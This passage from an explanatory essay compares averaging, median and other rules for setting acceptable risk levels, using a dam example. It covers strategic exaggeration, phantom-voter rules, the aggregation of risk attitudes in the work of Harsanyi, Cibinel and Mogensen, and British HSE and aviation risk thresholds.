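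Suppose the five people below the dam choose the weights by majority vote. If they already know one another's answers, they are in effect voting on the level, because suitable weights can produce any level from 1 to 1,000. Weights that produce 20 will beat weights that produce any other level, and the simplest way to get 20 is to give all the weight to the resident who wants it. In this case the sceptic is right that weighted averaging is just majority voting.

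But the five might choose the weights before anyone states a number, as Buchanan and Tullock imagined people choosing a decision rule. They might agree on equal weights and later find that the average is 216, which four of them would vote against. Their earlier vote gives the weights some authority, but it doesn't make the result a majority decision, just as a parliament's vote to appoint a judge doesn't make her rulings votes of parliament.

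### Why people exaggerate

So far everyone has answered honestly, but an average gives people a reason not to. Suppose the ballot allows any answer from 0 to 1,000 per million. The resident who wants 50 sees that the average will be 216. If he writes 0, it falls to 206. The residents who want 1, 10 and 20 have the same reason to write 0, while the boldest resident has already written the highest number allowed. The average is then 200, and nobody can get a better result by changing their own answer, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

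Renault and Trannoy prove a general result of this kind. Rank the members from the highest ideal level to the lowest, and write b₁, b₂, …, bₙ for these levels and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the members' weights. Write Wᵢ for the combined weight of the first i members, w₁ + … + wᵢ, and c for the highest answer the ballot allows, where the lowest is 0. In equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the result writes c and everyone who wants less writes 0. Only someone whose ideal level is exactly the result may write something in between. If c is at least as high as the lowest ideal level, the result is

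y = median(b₁, …, bₙ, cW₁, …, cWₙ₋₁)

With five people, equal weights and c = 1,000, the four extra numbers are 200, 400, 600 and 800. The full list is 1, 10, 20, 50, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and its middle number is 200.

The proof assumes that members know one another's ideal levels. In related work, Renault and Trannoy found that the result is nearly the same in a large group whose members don't know these levels.

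The formula comes closest to proving the sceptic's claim, because it shows that an average of strategic answers is a median. But only five of the nine numbers in the list are people's wishes. The other four depend on the weights and the ballot, and they change the result from 20 to 200.

The formula also shows that some disputes about weights are pointless, because if people exaggerate, the result doesn't depend on how the group divides weight among members who are all on the same side of it. As long as the boldest resident has a weight of 20%, the most cautious resident could have the other 80% and the result would still be 200.

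### Who designs the ballot?

Unequal power can come from the design of the ballot as much as from the weights, where the sceptic looks for it. The table shows what averaging with equal weights produces when people exaggerate. The last two columns are for a large town whose residents' ideal levels follow the illustrative distribution used earlier, centred on 20 per million.

| Highest answer allowed (per million) | Result for the five residents | Result for the town | Share of the town that wants less |
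|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 39 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 174 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 650 | 93% |

If the ballot allows numbers up to 10,000, the boldest resident writes 5,000 and the four others write 0. The average is then 1,000, which is the level he wants and the level the maximum rule would choose. If the ballot only allows numbers up to 40, the result is the median instead.

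An official could also average the logarithms of the answers. If the ballot runs from 1 to 1,000 per million, the result is 20, the median. The two residents who want more write 1,000, the two who want less write 1, and the one who wants 20 writes about 3, which brings the result to 20. With logarithms, the ballot's lower limit matters more than its upper limit, because cautious people can exaggerate by writing tiny fractions. If the lower limit were 0.001 per million, the result would be 10, and an extremely low limit would give 1, the same as the minimum rule. An official who sets the scale and range could therefore get the same result as the minimum, median or maximum rule from the same five people, and could truthfully say that everyone had equal weight.

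How far can exaggeration move the result from the honest average? Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, answer this for large groups. If the ballot runs from 0 to 1 and the honest average is μ, the result y satisfies

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ

If honest answers would average 0.5, weighted averaging must give a result between about 0.29 and 0.71, whereas a weighted majority vote could produce any level from 0 to 1. Averaging therefore prevents extreme results when opinion as a whole is moderate.

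The limits are much less reassuring for risks of death, where acceptable levels are usually close to zero. Suppose people may write any probability from 0 to 1, and the average would be 20 per million if everyone answered honestly. The result could then be anywhere between 10 and about 4,470 per million. The upper figure would arise in a town of 100,000 where 447 people want a risk of 4,470 per million and everyone else wants none. The 447 would write 1, which means certain death, and the others would write 0. Fewer than one person in 200 would get exactly the level they wanted, and that level would apply to everyone.

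Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting the answers people may give. Spain, for example, lets taxpayers direct at most 0.5% of their income tax to the Catholic Church or to non-governmental organisations. A limit makes exaggeration less effective, but somebody has to set it.

### Fixed votes

A group can avoid the problem by using a strategy-proof rule, under which nobody gains by misreporting. The economist Hervé Moulin described a large family of such rules in 1980. His theorem, as Renault and Trannoy state it, concerns rules that use only people's ideal levels, treat all members alike and never choose a level if another would be better for some members and worse for none. A rule of this kind is strategy-proof exactly when there are n − 1 fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ such that it always chooses

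median(b₁, …, bₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The fixed numbers, which economists call phantom voters, work like extra votes that the organisers cast before anyone else. The five people below the dam need four phantom voters, and putting these at different positions gives different familiar rules.

| Position of the four fixed votes | Result (per million) | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 1 | Minimum |
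| Three at 0, one at the top | 10 | Four of the five must accept |
| Two at 0, two at the top | 20 | Median |
| All at the top | 1,000 | Maximum |

The minimum and maximum rules are therefore the extremes of a family with majority voting in the middle. Under the median rule, the fixed votes cancel out, so the members' own votes decide the outcome. Under the minimum rule, all the fixed votes are for caution, so one cautious member is enough to complete a majority.

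The average of honest answers is outside the family. An average changes a little whenever anybody changes an answer, so nearly everyone has a reason to exaggerate. But if the four fixed votes are at 200, 400, 600 and 800, the result is 200, the same as when people exaggerate under an average with a limit of 1,000. Renault and Trannoy point out that when people exaggerate, equal-weight averaging always gives the same result as a rule with evenly spaced fixed votes. A group that likes the results could adopt the fixed-vote rule directly and let its members answer honestly. This doesn't work so simply with unequal weights, because the fixed votes then depend on how the members rank.

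Other methods aim to stay closer to the average of people's honest answers. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* looks for strategy-proof rules that estimate a population's mean, and finds some that do better than the median when the distribution is symmetric, but the five answers about the dam are far from symmetric on the probability scale. Núñez and Pivato show in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations* that, in a large enough electorate, a partly random rule can reward honest answers and still, with very high probability, give the same outcome as any chosen non-random rule. That might make honest averaging possible for a city, but five people are too few for the result to apply.

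### Do real voters exaggerate?

The formulas assume that people work out their best answer, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) asked participants to vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set at the mean of their votes. Renault and Trannoy call this the first experiment on manipulating the average. They report that it found no strong misrepresentation, with results between the honest average and the strategic prediction.

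Later laboratory experiments found more exaggeration. Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Under the mean rule, participants mostly voted for extremes when the best strategy was easy to see, and did so less when it was hard to work out. A version of the median rule, adjusted so that the three amounts fitted the budget, gave the groups a higher total payoff. Participants answered honestly more often under the median rule than under the mean, but less often than theory suggests.

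*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging mostly fails to make people honest. In theory, people still exaggerate unless the group drops every answer except the median. With a limit of 1,000, the five residents would end up at 200 if they kept all the answers, at 50 if they dropped one from each end (the resident who wants 50 would write 150 to get it) and at 20 if they dropped two from each end. In an experiment with groups of five, trimming did move the results towards the median member's ideal level. Participants with extreme ideals exaggerated somewhat less as trimming increased, but the effect was small until only the median remained.

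People may behave differently outside the laboratory. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, invited 510 students in Karlsruhe, in groups of 17, to divide €100 per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean of the votes and half used the median. The 140 students who voted did not vote significantly differently under the two rules. Only 5 of the 74 voters under the mean rule said they had voted untruthfully, compared with 6 of 66 under the median rule, where they had much less to gain from doing so.

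These students didn't know how the others would vote, and many may have cared little about how the money was divided. A resident who fears for her life, or a company that would profit from a cheaper dam, has more reason to vote strategically. The official can't easily predict whether people will answer honestly or strategically. If the ballot goes up to 10,000, honest answers would give the five residents a level of 216 and strategic answers would give 1,000.

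### Distances and ranks

Even if everyone is honest, averaging and majority voting count people's answers differently. Suppose the resident who wants 20 raises her answer to 40, while the boldest resident lowers his from 1,000 to 980. The average stays at 216 because the two changes cancel out, but the median doubles to 40.

Suppose instead that two newcomers join the original five, one wanting 0 and the other 1,000. The median stays at 20, because one newcomer falls on each side of it. The average rises to about 297, because 1,000 is much further from the original average than 0 is.

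Equal and opposite changes in people's preferred levels cancel out under equal-weight averaging, while equal numbers of people at opposite extremes cancel out under the median rule. Each principle can seem obvious, but Renault and Trannoy show that no rule can satisfy both if it must also adopt any level that everybody wants. A group therefore has to choose between them, and it can't settle that choice by appealing to "one person, one vote".

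Averaging also gives everyone the same power to move the number, while majority voting gives everyone the same power to tip the balance between two sides. If answers are capped at 1,000, each of the five residents can move the average by up to 200, whatever the others write. Under the median rule, a person's influence depends on the other answers. The resident who wants 20 can move the level anywhere between 10 and 50, but the boldest can move it only between 10 and 20.

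Counting distances may be fairer than majority voting, which ignores that someone far from the chosen level may lose more than someone close to it. But a large distance may show only that a person wrote a large number. Louis and colleagues quote Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". Unlike ranks, distances also change with the scale of measurement.

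### Can averaging protect a minority?

Majority voting can lead to majority tyranny, in which most members fix the level with no regard for the rest. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, two communities must divide public money between Arabic and Hebrew schools, and everyone cares about only one kind. The larger community can vote all the money to its own schools, although both pay taxes. With weighted averaging, if the smaller community has 30% of the weight, its schools get 30% of the money.

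Renault and Trannoy give a condition under which switching from majority voting to averaging helps a minority whose members all want more than the median voter does. If the minority's total weight is W, it is enough that

majority's level < cW < ideal level of the minority's median member

The first inequality ensures that the result moves towards the minority, and the second ensures that it doesn't move too far for most of the minority's members. So averaging helps when the minority has a large weight or the majority's choice is very far from what the minority wants.

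A small or poor minority can do worse under weighted averaging than under majority voting. In Ontario, tax payments determine the weights, and Catholics were poorer on average than other residents. Renault and Trannoy think Catholic schools may receive less under this system than they would under majority voting, though this is unlikely if the majority would have given them almost nothing.

For a minority that wants less than the median voter, the same reasoning applies with distances measured from the top of the ballot. Whether the minority wants less or more matters a lot for risk. Suppose one side in a town wants a yearly death risk of 10 per million and the other wants 100 per million. The table shows the level chosen when people exaggerate.

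| Rule | 40% want 10, 60% want 100 | 60% want 10, 40% want 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 100 | 10 |
| Average, answers up to 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Average, answers up to 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Average, answers up to 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

When the ballot's limit is 100, each minority gets a compromise, but when it is 1,000, the bold side gets everything it wants, even with only 40% of the votes. Bold people can write numbers far above their ideal level, while cautious people are already close to zero and can't go much lower. So averaging on the probability scale protects bold minorities easily, but protects cautious ones only if the ballot has a low limit.

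Such a limit can be looser than it would have to be under majority voting. A limit of 150 helps the cautious 40% in the table, although nobody in the town wants a risk above 100. Under majority voting, the limit would have no effect unless it was below 100. Renault and Trannoy prove a general version of this for minorities that need a lower bound on votes. They acknowledge that the right bound depends on what people want, so a group that writes one into its constitution will find it hard to adjust when opinions change.

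The majority may also respond to averaging in other votes. In Renault and Trannoy's second model, the members decide how much to spend before they decide how to divide it. If averaging gives the minority more say over the division, a majority that dislikes the expected result may vote to spend less. In some cases the minority would have been better off with a smaller share of a larger budget. A town that must average its safety standards might likewise vote for a smaller dam budget.

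Averaging may also resemble what elected representatives do when they bargain. In 1992, the governments of the European Community had to agree on how much to spend on its poorer regions. By Renault and Trannoy's count, five countries would gain from higher spending and seven would lose, and the gainers held about 41% of the votes in the Council. If every loser had asked for nothing and every gainer for the maximum, which Renault and Trannoy set at 1% of the Community's GDP, the weighted average would have been about 0.41%, close to the roughly 0.4% that the governments agreed on. But Renault and Trannoy admit that they had no clear basis for the 1% limit. A limit of 2% could have led to a figure as high as 0.82%, so this is weak evidence that the governments were in effect averaging.

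### Talking, changing the rules and keeping them

Democracy also includes discussion, which neither an average nor a majority count provides. People can question the engineers, explain their fears and change their minds before they vote. An official can average five postal answers without anyone finding out why the most cautious resident wrote 1. The group could talk first and average afterwards, but averaging makes the discussion easier to skip.

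Citizens of a democracy can also change a decision they regret. Averaging is democratic in this sense only if they can change the weights, the scale and the range of the ballot as well as their own answers. This also applies when an AI system collects the answers.

A majority that can change the rules can overturn an average. Suppose the five residents adopt an average that produces 200 per million. Four of them would prefer 20 to 200, so if any of them can call a new vote, the group will go back to the median. By Black's theorem, the same can happen to any average that differs from the median. An averaging rule will therefore last only if the majority chooses to keep it or cannot easily repeal it.

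The majority is not always in charge in a democracy, since many democracies deliberately put some matters beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. When Ontario's government tried to abolish the separate school boards, a court ruled that it could not, because this would violate the constitutional rights of the Catholic minority.

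## Can one rule respect everyone's attitude to risk?

A rule for choosing risks can go against the preferences of everyone it covers. In *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020), Simon Blessenohl posed a dilemma for people who choose on behalf of others with different attitudes to risk. As Cibinel (2022) describes it in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, they must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than another, or one that is sure to turn out worse than another.

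A case of this form needs only two people and a fair coin. Suppose an official must choose between options X and Y for Ann and Bob. The numbers measure welfare on the same scale for both.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ann 45, Bob 100 | Ann 45, Bob 0 |
| Y | Ann 101, Bob 46 | Ann 1, Bob 46 |

Ann and Bob both prefer X. Ann is cautious, and her utility is the square root of her welfare. X gives her a utility of √45, or about 6.71, and Y gives her an expected utility of (√101 + √1)/2, or about 5.52. Bob is risk-neutral, so X is worth 50 to him and Y is worth 46.

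But if the official ignores who gets which outcome, Y gives a better set of outcomes whichever way the coin lands. On heads, X's outcomes are 45 and 100, and Y's are 46 and 101. On tails, X's are 0 and 45, and Y's are 1 and 46.

Three principles conflict here. Ex ante Pareto requires the group to prefer a risky option if every member prefers it before anyone knows the outcome, so the official should choose X. Statewise dominance, as Nebel (2020) calls it in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, requires her to choose an option whose outcome is better in every possible state of the world, here both heads and tails. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare. Together, statewise dominance and anonymity support choosing Y.

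### Three rules and the same answer

The official could try to find one attitude to risk that suits the pair. She could add up their welfare in each outcome and judge the total as Ann would, following the minimum rule, or as Bob would, following the maximum rule. She could also average their attitudes. Ann's utility is welfare to the power 0.5 and Bob's is welfare to the power 1, so the average exponent is 0.75. The table shows the sure total worth as much as each option.

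| Method | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's attitude, applied to the total | 87.9 | 90.1 | Y |
| The halfway attitude, applied to the total | 91.5 | 93.6 | Y |
| Bob's attitude, applied to the total | 95 | 97 | Y |
| Each person's own valuation, then added up | 95 | 76.5 | X |

The total is 145 or 45 under X and 147 or 47 under Y, so anyone who prefers more to less will choose Y. Whether the official uses the minimum, maximum or average makes no difference, but the order of the steps does, because she chooses X if she first asks what each option is worth to each person and then adds up the answers.

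In 2022, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a group should average its members' risk functions, giving more weight to cautious members, and apply the result to the value of whole outcomes. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) objects that a rule meant to respect people's attitudes shouldn't permit a choice that all of them oppose. Pettigrew replies that decision-makers owe people a justification for the risk function they use, and that evidence and a theory of value may settle everything else.

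Mogensen finds this reply unpersuasive, and his reasons also apply to Ann and Bob. If Ann asks why she got Y, the official can say that she averaged Ann's attitude with Bob's. But the official would have chosen Y using any other attitude too, so averaging did not take account of their attitudes.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The dispute goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit two of his papers, from 1953 and 1955, with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. His aggregation theorem, in the 1955 paper, assumes that each member follows expected utility theory, that the group does so too, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

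U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann's weight is 10 and Bob's is 1, which makes their weighted utilities equal when both have 0 units of welfare and when both have 100. X is then worth 167.1 on heads and 67.1 on tails, while Y is worth 146.5 on heads and 56 on tails. X is better in both cases, so the group can follow ex ante Pareto without violating statewise dominance.

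The rule violates anonymity instead. If the coin lands tails, the group prefers Ann having 45 and Bob nothing to Ann having 1 and Bob 46, although the second outcome has a higher total and leaves the worse-off person with more. Ann gets this priority because she is cautious about gambles, even though the coin has already landed.

Harsanyi, who measured welfare by utility, would not have seen this as a drawback. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised an objection similar to the one behind Dietrich's risk-impartial utilitarianism. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) explains that if we can measure welfare without looking at people's choices between gambles, Harsanyi has no argument for treating everyone as risk-neutral about welfare.

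### Complaints after the coin has landed

Cibinel offers a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma based on individual complaints. If the coin lands heads, Y gives Bob 46 instead of the 100 he would get under X. If it lands tails, Y gives Ann 1 instead of 45. Whoever gets less can complain that the official ignored their preference for X. Under X, Ann gets less than under Y on heads and Bob gets less on tails, but the official can reply that both preferred X. If such complaints count in judging outcomes, Y need not be better than X, whichever way the coin lands.

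A rule that respects everyone's attitude to risk cannot judge outcomes by welfare alone. Cibinel argues for this with an example of two people who are ill. One medicine will fully cure one of them, giving that person 10 units of welfare, and leave the other at 0, with each equally likely to be the one cured. Another medicine will certainly give both 5 units. Ex ante Pareto favours the first medicine if both people like risk and the second if both dislike it. To follow ex ante Pareto without choosing a medicine whose outcome is worse in every state, the official must rank the unequal outcome above the equal one when both people like risk and below it when both dislike risk, even though the welfare in each outcome is the same in both cases.

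Cibinel also proves that theories that respect people's attitudes in this way either fail to respect the value of welfare in at least one important sense or, like Harsanyi's sum with Ann and Bob, give some people's welfare priority in riskless choices because of their attitude to risk. Ann's complaint seems a good reason not to impose Y on her, but it is harder to see why her caution should give her a larger share of something that involves no risk.

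### When everyone has the same attitude

The conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. In an example from Mogensen (2022), an earlier version of Mogensen's paper, two people have 5 units each, and a coin toss would leave one with 11 and the other with nothing. The total is sure to rise from 10 to 11. But both people have the risk function r(p) = p², so the toss is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, and both prefer to keep their 5 units. The minimum, the maximum and the average of their attitudes are identical, so choosing between these rules can't resolve the conflict.

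A concern for equality would favour keeping 5 each, but it can lead to conflict in other cases. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a climate change that will benefit either the extreme latitudes or the low latitudes and harm the other. Either way, the distribution of well-being will be much worse than without the change. But if nobody knows which region will gain, each person's expected utility may not fall, so an egalitarian who looks only at people's prospects would call the change harmless.

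Nebel uses conflicts like these against Buchak's argument that people behind a veil of ignorance would give extra weight to the worse off. In his example, Cat and Dan face two equally likely states. Both give the worse outcome a weight of 3/4, as the risk function r(p) = p² implies, and the group gives the worse-off person the same weight.

| Option | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value to Cat, to Dan | Value to the group in state 1, in state 2 |
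|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 29, 39 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 |

If the group values each outcome first and then allows for risk, C is worth 32 and D 31.5, so it chooses C even though both Cat and Dan prefer D. If it first works out what each option is worth to each person and then gives extra weight to the lower value, D is worth 31.5 and E 32, so it chooses E even though D is better in both states.

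Nebel argues that a person behind the veil would use neither method. She would instead treat the four combinations of person (Cat or Dan) and state as equally likely. This approach leads her to choose D in both comparisons, but in other cases it violates both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. The criticism does not apply to Buchak's default to caution for a single stranger, because Nebel's cases all require at least two people.

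### Should caution count when there is no risk?

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a conflict that doesn't involve inequality. They consider how to compare how well off people are when they face different gambles and have different attitudes to risk. They prove that no ranking can simultaneously satisfy statewise dominance, follow each person's own preferences between gambles, and ignore attitudes to risk when there is no risk.

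Once people know which state they are in, no risk is left, so their attitudes to risk can't affect how well off they are. This is true in every state, so by statewise dominance their attitudes can't affect the ranking before the state is known either. The ranking therefore can't follow the preferences of both a cautious person and a bold one who disagree about two gambles.

In their example, a cautious person with square-root utility has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, which is worth as much to her as a certain 22,500. A risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000, which is worth 23,000 to him. By these figures he is better off, yet he has less money than she does in either state. An official who relied on such figures might pay for lessons that make future people less cautious, even if the cost was sure to leave those people poorer.

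Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore think that giving up statewise dominance is the least attractive response. They consider two others reasonable. A society could treat caution as a burden that makes people worse off even when nothing is uncertain, or it could replace people's own attitudes with one it finds acceptable. They know of no theory for choosing that attitude. Their result also covers groups whose members all share the same fate, so it applies to the people below the dam.

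*Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) adds the requirement that a group should become more cautious when all its members do. If the group also respects ex ante Pareto, and everyone follows expected utility theory, its ranking of gambles must match one particular member's. It must match the same member's ranking even if people's attitudes to risk change, as long as everyone's preferences between sure outcomes stay the same. The minimum rule is less rigid, because whoever becomes the most cautious member decides.

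### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Ex ante Pareto is less convincing when people agree only because their beliefs and values differ in offsetting ways. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Suppose a new dam is sure to save a homeowner and a tenant 1 unit each. The homeowner would lose 80 units if it failed but thinks the chance of failure is 1%, so she expects to lose 0.8. The tenant would lose only 10 units but thinks the chance is 9%, so he expects to lose 0.9. Both want the dam because each expects to lose less than the 1 unit it saves them.

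If engineers show that the chance is 5%, the homeowner's expected loss rises to 4 and she changes her mind, while the tenant's falls to 0.5. An official who had averaged their beliefs and their losses separately would have calculated an expected loss of 5% × 45 = 2.25 and rejected the dam they both wanted.

Asking people how much risk they would accept separates their values from their beliefs about the actual risk. The homeowner would accept up to 1.25% and the tenant up to 10%. If the actual risk is 5%, the minimum rule blocks the dam, while the maximum rule and an equal-weight average of about 5.6% allow it. The minimum rule then overrules a unanimous vote for the dam, but the homeowner voted for it because they underestimated the risk.

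Pettigrew points out that even people who follow expected utility theory can unanimously oppose the option with the greatest expected welfare if they disagree about probabilities. Cibinel instead limits ex ante Pareto to people who have the same evidence and rational preferences. Ann and Bob meet this condition, since they agree about the coin and know what each would get. Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest that people with different attitudes to risk may still have incompatible reasons, for example if one thinks about threats and another about opportunities. But Ann wants X because it makes her safe, Bob wants it because it gives him more on average, and both can be right.

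### People who may never exist

A dam can affect who settles in the valley and has children there, and so who is born. Mogensen argues that respect for attitudes to risk fails in such cases. To work out what a gamble is worth to a person, an official needs to know that person's welfare in every outcome, but a person has no level of welfare, not even zero, in an outcome where they are never born.

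The official could count only people who will exist whatever she does, but this would leave out most of the distant future. Or she could work out what an option is worth to the members of each possible population, assuming that population exists, and then apply a risk function to the totals. Mogensen reports a counterexample by Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three equally likely states each have a different population and everyone has the risk function r(p) = p². Total welfare is 4 in the first state and 10 in each of the others, so the option is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67.

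Suppose one more person, Csaba, exists in the third state, with a life worth 1 unit, without making anyone else worse off. The second and third states then have the same three people, so the official has to apply their attitudes to the uncertainty between those states. Two of them have an even chance of 10 units or nothing, worth 2.5 to each, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 unit or nothing, worth 0.25. Their total is 5.25 instead of 10, which lowers the option's value to about 4.56. The official would therefore prefer that Csaba had never existed, although his life is worth living and harms nobody.

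Mogensen concludes that no rule he knows of both respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. Someone may yet find one, but until then, an official who assigns cautious tolerances to the valley's unborn residents needs some justification other than respect for their attitudes.

### What a single threshold leaves out

A threshold can't capture Ann and Bob's preference for X. If the harm is that somebody ends up with less than 10 units, both options carry a 50% risk of it, so any limit on that risk either permits both or forbids both. Ann and Bob prefer X because of who bears the risk, which the threshold doesn't take into account.

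This causes no problem when people state tolerances for a single project that would affect them all alike, and agree on its probability of failure. The minimum, the maximum and the weighted average all lie within the range of the members' tolerances, so each rule permits a project that everyone accepts and forbids one that everyone refuses. If the project were better in every state, everyone would accept it at any probability of failure.

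Applying an old threshold to a new project can contradict what every resident wants, because tolerance for small risks is roughly proportional to the benefit. Suppose a second dam would bring the five residents thirty times the benefit of the first, with a yearly death risk of 25 per million. The most cautious resident would accept about 30 per million, so all five want the dam, but the old minimum of 1 forbids it. If a project had a hundredth of the original benefit and a risk of 100 per million, even the boldest resident would refuse, since he would accept only about 10. The old average of 216 and the old maximum of 1,000 would still permit it.

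An old threshold can also violate statewise dominance. Suppose the second dam could fail only in a storm that would drown the whole valley anyway, and such a storm has a yearly chance of 5 per million. The dam gives residents cheaper electricity until any such storm, so they are better off with it in every state. But a limit of 1 per million on the yearly chance of dam failure forbids the dam. Limits set by the average or the maximum would violate dominance in the same way if the storm were likely enough.

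| How the group uses the rule | Ex ante Pareto | Statewise dominance |
|---|---|---|
| New tolerances for one project that affects everyone alike | All three rules satisfy it | All three satisfy it |
| One attitude to risk, applied to total welfare | All three can violate it | All three satisfy it |
| An old threshold, applied to a new project | All three can violate it: the minimum mostly by blocking projects everyone wants, the maximum mostly by permitting projects nobody wants | All three can violate it, the minimum most easily |

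The five residents could avoid the errors in the last row by stating new tolerances for every project, but a government that licenses thousands of dams, factories and medicines can't ask everyone each time.

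## Who sets acceptable risk in practice?

Governments can't ask everyone about every project, so regulators usually set general limits and apply them to many projects. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators have chosen these limits. Some looked at the risks people take in ordinary activities such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use a limit of 1 in a million for an individual's yearly risk of death.

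Copying limits hasn't produced agreement about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances. Under Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations, the threshold is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The hazards differ, but national attitudes can hardly explain so large a gap, since most of the variation in the experiments with students in 30 countries was within countries. Who wrote the limit and for what purpose probably matter more.

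### A ceiling with a trade-off below it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, uses the two British nuclear limits given at the start to divide risks into bands. HSE set out these bands in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public (per million) | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
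| Above 100 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| 1 to 100 | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 | Keep up existing precautions |

HSE derived the ceiling from the risks workers take. It judged about 1,000 per million a year to be the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Fishermen faced more, as did small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots, but HSE treated them as exceptions. It then decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. That limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, 1 per million, is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which HSE thought too small to change how people behave.

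The workers' figure resembles the maximum rule with the most extreme answers removed, because it follows the sizeable group that accepts the most risk. But miners accept danger in return for wages, and some may have had no better job available, so their choices are weak evidence of what a pensioner living beside a chemical plant would accept for no pay. Dividing by ten allows for this difference, but the choice of ten is a judgement. Four of the five people below the dam would reject a risk of 100 per million, while the lower boundary equals the most cautious resident's answer.

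Between the two boundaries, operators have to weigh the cost of reducing a risk against the lives it would save. Suppose a dam exposes 10,000 people to a yearly death risk of 50 per million, killing one person every two years on average. A stronger spillway would halve the risk. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the spillway would be worth about £250,000 a year. The owner must build it even if it costs somewhat more than that, because he is exempt only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk were 150 per million, he would normally have to bring it below 100 per million whatever the cost, or close the dam.

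HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) calls the ceiling in this hybrid rule an equity-based criterion, which gives every individual a right to some level of protection, and the trade-off a utility-based one. The trade-off alone would put no upper limit on anyone's risk. Suppose a dam saves a million people £1 each per year and has a 10% yearly chance of killing the five who live below it. The trade-off would allow the dam, because the expected loss is half a death a year, valued at £500,000, and the savings are £1 million. The ceiling forbids it, because each of the five would face 1,000 times the permitted risk. But a ceiling alone would let an owner leave the risk at 99 per million even when a cheap repair could bring it down to 10.

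Like the minimum rule, the ceiling gives each person a claim that other people's gains normally can't outweigh, but it doesn't give anyone a veto, because the most cautious person has no part in setting it. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Most decisions therefore depend on what firms and inspectors consider reasonably practicable.

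In 1992, HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risks, acting through public discussion and representative institutions. It had published a first version of this document for comment in 1988, after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station called for one. A later inquiry, under Michael Barnes, proposed a limit of 10 per million for people living near a new station at Hinkley Point. HSE kept its general ceiling of 100 per million but adopted 10 per million as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could meet it.

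Parliament had some influence on the limit for large accidents. HSE treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. It based this limit on the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament debated and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

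Public opinion can also outweigh risk estimates. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government proposed to license commercial providers of such activities. The past risk of death was low, and Britain normally reserves licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. The plan nevertheless won support in a public consultation and became law in 1996.

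### One failure in a billion hours

The American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft, so it is less strict than it seems beside HSE's bands. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems combined is less than one accident per 10 million hours. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total risk.

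European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains the starting figure. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators thought that new designs should do no worse. They therefore based the limit on the industry's past record, without asking passengers what risk they would accept.

If every aircraft only just met the aim and every accident caused by system failures killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew 50 hours a year would face a yearly death risk of 5 per million from such accidents. A pilot who flew 800 hours would face 80 per million. Both figures fall in HSE's middle band.

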